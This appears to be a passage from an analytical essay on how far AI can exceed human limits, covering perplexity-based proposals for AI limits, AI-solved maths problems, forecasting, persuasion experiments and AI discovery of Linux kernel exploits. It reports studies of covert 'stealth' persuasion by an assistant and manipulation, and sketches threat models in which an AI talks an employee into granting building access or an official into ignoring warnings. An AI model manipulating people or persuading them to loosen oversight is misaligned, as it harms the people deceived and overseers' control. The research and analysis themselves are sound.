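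In 1951 Claude Shannon used people's guesses to estimate the entropy of English. He asked a subject to guess the next letter of a passage until the guess was right, and calculated bounds from the number of guesses. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next letter instead, and arrived at about 1.3 bits. If bettors don't know the true probabilities, their results give only an upper bound, so a better predictor may get a lower figure. Language models have since got below one bit per character on text from Wikipedia, although the earlier subjects saw different text.

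In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting text. In one experiment, people guessed the next token of a passage. In another, they saw the true token and a false one and gave the odds that each was correct, which allowed the researchers to estimate human perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse than even fairly small models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3. The participants had little practice at this unusual task, so training might have narrowed the gap. Still, models had clearly passed ordinary people at predicting text, while remaining far behind them at most other things.

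Researchers also estimate *H* from curves that flatten. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model fitted the loss of models with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text to

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28.

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, which leaves *E* as the estimated floor. DeepMind estimated *E* at 1.69. Researchers at Epoch AI later recovered most of the data from a chart in the study, refitted the same kind of curve and got about 1.82. The corresponding perplexities are 5.4 and 6.2. This kind of extrapolation assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data, and here two fits to almost the same data gave different floors.

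Even an accurate estimate of the lowest possible loss, *H*, would not set a limit on what models can do. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains how to forecast ability from a model's loss, *L*. For each token, a judge who knows the true probabilities gains an average of *L* − *H* units of evidence that a machine wrote the text. If that excess is 0.1, the judge needs about 46 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 (ln 100 ≈ 4.6). Halving the excess doubles the length of text that passes for human. Liu calculated from the trend in loss that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output.

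By 2026, AI models were writing research papers in mathematics with far less computing power than the calculation estimated. The estimate was for producing text that an ideal judge could not tell from a person's, a standard that a correct proof does not have to meet. The calculation also assumed that developers would only make the same kind of model larger.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

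In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use this score to help set shared limits on AI. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes AI development as mostly training better predictors and argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. The limits would be "based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), and developers would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

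OpenAI has also published its own scores. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

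The scores also show that a flattening curve can steepen again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone extending the earlier trend would have expected the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 to take more than six years, but at the later rate it takes less than one.

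Part of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. The blogger doubts this but raises a related problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.9 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new system divides the same passage into 900 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the average loss rises to 1.0, which makes the model look worse.

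Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

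| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. He also argued that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training, he argued, would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers harder to keep safe. He would add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

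A further, technical problem is that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% probability on every question with two possible answers. It always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is only 0.24.

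Perplexity fits even less well with what OpenAI's leaders proposed a week after Pachocki. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They suggested perplexity as the measure and did not say where the first limit should be. But a limit relative to people needs a human baseline, and small models had already passed people on this scale by 2022. Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another from the same developer, but not how far either is ahead of a scientist or a hacker.

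### Open problems in mathematics

The human baseline for a famous open problem is the work of a whole profession, often over many decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 working with internal Claude models.

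OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

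The 32% and the 9% measure different things. The first counts successes by anybody, with any number of attempts, on the 100 most-discussed problems. The second covers one model's attempts at a much longer list, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining problems a better model or a larger budget could solve. Because open problems are by definition ones that people have not solved, people start with a score of zero on a test made up of them, however good they are at the rest of mathematics.

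The slow progress before 2026 showed little about the limit. A problem may stay open because it has no proof, because every proof is too long to find, or because few people have spent enough time on it with the right ideas, and a record of failure looks the same in each case. We now know that the first explanation was wrong for the problems that have since been solved.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer gave some evidence that people miss combinations of ideas. Sauer had long used a trick that replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used the same trick. People already had this trick but had not applied it to either problem. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought of one of the new results as "complete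 science fiction".

Leech and colleagues classed 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, so most did not come from lucky searches for exceptions. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones over the past decade. Much of the advantage may still come from the number of problems attempted, since no group of people could give 4,000 problems serious attention in a few months. But quantity alone is a poor explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best mathematicians had worked on.

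None of these estimates measures practical power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

### Forecasting events

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought people were already close to the irreducible error.

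The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes this claim precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Lower scores are better, and no forecaster can remove the second term. For an event with a 30% chance, that term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% will score 0.22 on average, and so looks very close to the limit.

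But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose more research would show that half of these events have a 10% chance and the other half 50%. The average is still 30%, but the irreducible part falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. So a forecaster who reads more can beat a limit that seemed to come from chance. AI has an advantage here. In a test described by Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster cited 212 sources for one forecast, which took five minutes and cost $8.

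In the best measured results, from mid-2026, AI was about level with the top human forecasters. People took the first two places in the spring edition of the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal tournament, which has about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. An Astral Codex Ten post estimated that, on a separate Metaculus scale, the best AI systems stood at around 31 and the top professionals at 36, which implied parity in about six months. The post also reported that several people in the field thought AI was already closer. It concluded that AI might be slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

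Fifty questions are too few to reliably rank forecasters this close together. If one forecaster has a 55% chance of beating another on each question, the better one will win the majority of fifty questions only about 71% of the time. The summer tournament's intermediate results support this, since only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

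Trading profits are harder to interpret, because an AI system can make a great deal of money by covering more markets than a person can, even if none of its forecasts is better than an expert's. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such systems can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours for each. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits.

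By mid-2026 these results had cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but had not refuted it. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for AI that matches trained people, and their comparison was with teams. If AI stops improving once it matches the best people, that would be good evidence for a ceiling near the human level. If it instead keeps improving at the 0.9 points a month reported by Astral Codex Ten, it would be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. Even then, the result would apply to questions that resolve within months and have clear answers, and would be much weaker evidence about predicting the effects of a policy over decades.

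### Fields without a clear score

A long record of slow human progress is weak evidence of where the limit is, and this is the lesson that carries over best to other fields. Chess experts misjudged the endgame of two bishops against a knight, and generations of failed attempts to settle the Riemann hypothesis did not show that it was out of reach. There is no reason to think experts judge limits better in fields where their mistakes are harder to detect.

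We can't use the size of these gaps to estimate the gaps in pathogen design, hacking, persuasion or manufacturing. A lead of 700 Elo points has no equivalent in persuasion or biology, and a demanding task can leave almost no room to improve on the best humans, as draughts does. Progress in the four fields also may not be as fast, because in games and formal mathematics a system can fail many times with little loss and learn from each failure.

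People also need feedback to improve. Sotala reports a 1992 comparison of professions in which the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants but poor performance among clinical psychologists, parole officers and intelligence analysts. In some fields, experienced people are hardly better than novices. This may be because the outcome is mostly chance, which would leave little room to do better than humans, or because nobody has been able to learn the skill, which could leave a lot.

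One way to tell these apart is to give a simple rule the same information as the expert. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared the two across 136 studies of human behaviour and health, and found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The clinicians therefore fell short of the limit by at least that much. This test requires a record of outcomes. An intruder usually learns quickly whether an attempt to enter a computer has worked, but someone designing a new material has to make and test it, and may not be able to tell from a failed experiment which step went wrong.

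## Persuasion: how far AI exceeds expert persuaders and where the effect may level off

Persuaders also get poor feedback, because they rarely find out what a person would have thought without the conversation. In experiments, researchers provide this comparison by randomly assigning some people to a persuasive conversation and others to a control group that discusses something neutral. Everyone then rates how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the persuasion group averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is ten points.

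An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show whether anyone will act on the new opinion, since people can choose a different number without giving anything up. A follow-up survey can show whether the change lasts, but only among people who answer it. To measure behaviour, researchers offer a real choice, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a payment, but so far these choices have all required little effort or money.

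An AI's success at changing opinions is a doubtful guide to its success at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about eight real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed opinions and how much it increased signing. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could still be about 0.5. But the two effects also occurred mainly in different people, with opinions changing mostly among those who had not supported the cause and signing rising mostly among those who already had.

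### AI against expert persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), also led the hardest test of AI against human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It consisted of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. Every group of human persuaders changed participants' opinions, but AI changed them more.

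| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
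| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, roughly 40% further than the coached debaters did and almost three times as far as random laypeople did. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while its other leads come from pooled data from three.

The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, the debaters' effect was one point higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of these 318 estimates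 was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. AI's lead of 14.7 pence is a revised figure; Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported 10.8 pence from the first version of the study in June. The lead is clear, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, although they normally speak to donors.

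Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants made a new choice about £1 four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. A threat model that depends on people staying persuaded for most of a year after one conversation should start from an effect of about two points rather than thirteen.

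### Better arguments or more of them

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the AI's greater persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to roughly human length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

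The limits also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in each conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

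These results suggest that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes in each conversation. If its arguments had been better word for word, it should have won even at human length. Instead, the restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it wrote roughly a quarter more text in total because it had more exchanges per conversation (6.4 against 4.7). However, the instruction to write briefly may have made the AI's arguments worse, and the researchers changed speed and length together, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

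The donation result is harder to explain by the amount of information the AI gave. In the petition study, conversations with many facts about the issue were effective at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches tested. In the donation study, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything they were asked about, including empathy, though those ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

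The size of a quantity advantage depends on the human baseline. The human persuaders worked alone, wrote each message during the conversation and could not paste in text. A campaign team could prepare strong answers in advance, and a person with an AI model could copy its replies. The experiments therefore show that AI can outperform one expert typing live, but not that it can outperform an organised team with prepared material.

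The reader's time and patience would also limit how much an AI could gain by writing more, long before its writing speed did. In a typical conversation the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words, which take around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If tripling the number of claims again added the same amount, the reader would have to spend about 24 minutes reading.

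In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation for AI's advantage. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another participant who earned a bonus for succeeding.

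| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so even Claude misled only a minority of those who would otherwise have been right. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than people when it argued for wrong answers, but not overall.

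Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude did better partly because it used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". But in the contest with experts, AI used fewer such words than people, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. The number of claims is the better-supported explanation for AI's lead on policy opinions, but it may not apply to a quiz, where a confident tone could matter more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that results varied widely across comparisons between AI and people, largely because of differences in context.

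### Larger models and longer conversations

Early results suggested that AI persuasion might soon level off. In a 2025 study described by Bocconi University, Hackenburg, Paul Röttger and colleagues had 24 language models write political messages of about 200 words and showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. A single message moved opinions by 5.8 points on average, about as much as a human-written one. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The researchers estimated that increasing a model's size from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than one point.

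Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. After the researchers adjusted for this, size made no difference. This looks like a ceiling for short messages, since a model that always stays on the subject has little room to improve at it.

The limit in the earlier study came partly from its format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the models moved opinions 41% and 52% further than 200-word messages from the same models. About 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

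Larger models were more persuasive in conversations too, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, gaining another 13 points through size alone would take about 150 million times as much computing power. Later training made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A forecast based only on model size could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive future models will be.

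Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of the factors they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The 2026 contest with experts used several newer models, but AI's effect was no higher than 15.9 points. This is only weak evidence that the effect is levelling off, because the two studies used different issues and questions.

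### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of their members had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

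The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But even among people who did see the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

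The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight away, while some of the quiet arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the quiet method's effect was 0.099, which is three times the overall figure but still well under a third of the open conversation's 0.36. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could argue more forcefully, but Velez and colleagues expect this would make the effort easier to detect.

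In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 450 people decided how they would split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people chose to split the money. This doesn't contradict the Save the Children results, because giving advice is different from raising funds.

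### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This is narrower than predicting that AI will not be more persuasive than people. A fair test would compare AI with trained persuaders, ideally in teams, at getting people to do something that leaves them worse off.

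No experiment has compared AI with expert persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. The contest with experts used trained persuaders, but changing an opinion about policy does almost no harm to the person who changes it. Donations don't settle the matter either, because people often give to charity voluntarily, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. In the quiz, people did lose money by giving wrong answers, but the human persuaders were ordinary participants.

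The critics' evidence has similar gaps. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them, but that experiment concerned opinions. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are a serious reason to worry about harm, but they do not show that AI is better than trained people at causing it, because they include no comparison with people and it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed.

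The prediction also combines two different tasks: persuading people to do something they know will hurt them, and misleading them about what the act will do, as a fraudster does. People in the quiz chose wrong answers because they believed those answers were right, so the quiz is evidence against the prediction only if misleading people counts, and its stakes were small. There is hardly any evidence either way on whether people can be persuaded to harm themselves knowingly.

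The prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were already close to the limit in persuasion, but people fell short of it when changing opinions by text. Narayanan and Kapoor did say it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as "limited patience". Slow typing might be another, since AI only tied with the coached debaters when it had to write at their speed. But someone who uses AI to persuade people will not slow it down, so the faster version is the relevant one for a threat model.

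Ethical limits may prevent a decisive test of how persuasive AI can be. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their reasoning. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of policy, finance and health. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country, and using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. The researchers measured only mild stand-ins for harm, because causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. They also compared the model with written information rather than human persuaders, so their results do not show how far AI can surpass people at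 persuasion.

### How high the ceiling could be

Experiments cover only a small part of what people mean by extreme persuasion. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* sets out a scale for the rest.

| Level | What a system at this level could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as someone in your life who really wants something, or the best local car salesman |
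| 3. Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | Do this with many people at once, choosing what suits each of them |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of |

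The post's author would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible. Beating champion debaters does not place AI at level 3, because the levels measure what a persuader can get people to do, and the debaters were only trying to change strangers' opinions in short chats. An AI system could win that contest and still be worse than a person's mother at getting that person to do something for her, such as send flowers.

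One argument for a low ceiling is that a persuader has little to work with. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. It compares a persuader limited to a few hundred words with a superhuman chess program that starts with half its pieces and loses to a mediocre player. The argument is convincing for short messages but weaker for an assistant that somebody consults every day for years, because it can use far more words and learns much more about the person.

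Persuasion also often depends on having something to offer. A salesman can let you drive the car, and an employer can offer money and status. An AI system has none of these by default, though it could acquire them or work for somebody who has them. The limit on AI persuasion therefore depends partly on whether bribery, threats and fraud count as persuasion, because a system restricted to honest argument has fewer ways to influence people than one that can use them.

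People also learn to resist AI persuasion. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. After people caught one of its wrong answers, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become more sceptical of human persuaders in the same way. This resistance depends on catching the mistake, which is easier in a trivia quiz than in politics. Knowing that a machine wrote something may not help, since labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

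Competing messages also limit persuasion. In the experiments described so far, nobody argued for the other side. In an election, both campaigns could use AI, and their effects would partly cancel out. AI could then be much more persuasive than human campaigners without changing the result much.

The strongest evidence for a high ceiling is that some charismatic leaders and cult founders have persuaded others to give up almost everything for a cause. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites powerful historical figures to argue that a slight edge would be enough. But it is unclear how much of these people's success came from skill. Rasputin's influence over the Russian royal family, as *levels of superpersuasion* points out, depended on their belief that he could heal their sick son. If thousands of people have the same talent and one of them meets the right circumstances, people will remember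 that one as uniquely persuasive. Better evidence would be a person who succeeded repeatedly in very different settings.

AI might also become more persuasive by knowing more about the person it is talking to. In the 2025 experiments, giving models the person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party added only 0.4 points on average. This is good evidence that simple demographic targeting adds little, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that knows someone's fears, debts and friendships. The forum post suggests, without data, that distinguishing more than about a hundred types of person would probably make little difference.

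Long relationships could add to the effect, because each conversation might build on what remains of the last one's effect. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 13 points and 40% of the total effect survives until the next conversation a month later. The effect just after each conversation would then climb from 13 points towards a limit of 13/(1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. The true limit could be higher, because some of the effect lasts much longer than this model implies. It could also be lower, because people who have already moved have less room to move again and may get tired of the subject. The experiment with eight weeks of quiet persuasion showed no clear build-up, but most of its arguments were brief.

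There is much less evidence for the top levels. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on people willing to go along with it. In experiments on rats, researchers have triggered seizures by activating particular neurons, but they had to alter the neurons and shine light directly on the brain. Level 5 would require a system to work out the state of a particular brain and then trigger an exact response in it using only words or sounds. Nobody has proved this impossible, but we know of nothing close to it.

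### What nobody has tested

No one has compared AI with experienced negotiators or salespeople in this way, or with a person whom the listener already knows and trusts. The main contests used text, and people might do better by voice or face to face. However, Hackenburg and colleagues mention that in studies of political messages, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which is some evidence against a large difference.

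Researchers could fairly easily compare AI with a team that has prepared its material, to see how much of AI's lead remains against a better human baseline, or have two persuaders argue with the same person, to see how much remains when another persuader opposes it. They could also repeat full conversations over many months to find out whether the effects accumulate.

Persuading people to make large sacrifices is the hardest case to study. In a threat model, an employee might give an AI system access to a secure building, or an official might ignore a warning because the system has explained it away. Researchers can stage such decisions with actors or invented stakes, but people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. We can infer little from the published experiments about how often AI would persuade a trained employee who could lose their job or go to prison for agreeing.

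## Cyber offence: how many flaws remain and how secure systems can be made

Hackers get better feedback than persuaders, and a tester can repeat an attack on a copy of the system as often as the budget allows. AI systems can therefore practise hacking, and researchers can measure their skill. How far attackers could surpass today's best hackers depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered, how the speed and cost of finding flaws compare with those of repairing them, and how secure a system can be in principle.

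### Sparse or dense flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system is supposed to prevent, such as reading another user's files. In a 2014 talk, the security analyst Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Repairing ten makes an attacker's search much harder if a program has 20, but changes almost nothing if it has 20,000. Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times the going price and publish them all, which makes sense only if they are sparse. The answer also affects how much room there is to improve on human hackers, because even the best searcher soon runs out of flaws if they are sparse, while a better or cheaper searcher can keep finding more if they are dense.

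The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many flaws a system contains, including those nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* turn up in both, the total is about *ab*/*c*, provided the searches are independent. Two searches that find 100 flaws each suggest a total of 200 if they share 50, but 2,000 if they share only five.

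Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of them within a year. These rates fit the view that flaws are fairly dense, but they depend on how many people search and where. People who use the same tools on the same popular programs will often find the same flaws, even if the programs contain thousands more that those tools cannot detect.

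A falling rate of discovery is also ambiguous, because reports become rarer both when flaws run out and when the available methods have found all they can. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of reports about OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Reports of flaws in the oldest code had become less frequent, which suggested that those flaws were slowly running out. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, since repaired. That flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Many of the other flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old.

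### The discoveries of 2026

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, provides the best evidence because its code and repairs are public. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, developers repaired about 500 publicly catalogued flaws per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 in version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions, confirmed that these figures are for flaws repaired, not new flaws introduced. Many of the flaws may not be dangerous, because kernel developers assign catalogue numbers as a precaution. TechSpot (2026) reports that most are low priority.

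OpenAI's results are more informative because its AI agents had to show that each flaw was usable. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that found 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. Such a flaw lets someone who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, so an outsider would first need another way in. The fuller breakdown below comes from OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

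| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws identified | 1,724 |
| Flaws the agents used to take full control | 948 |
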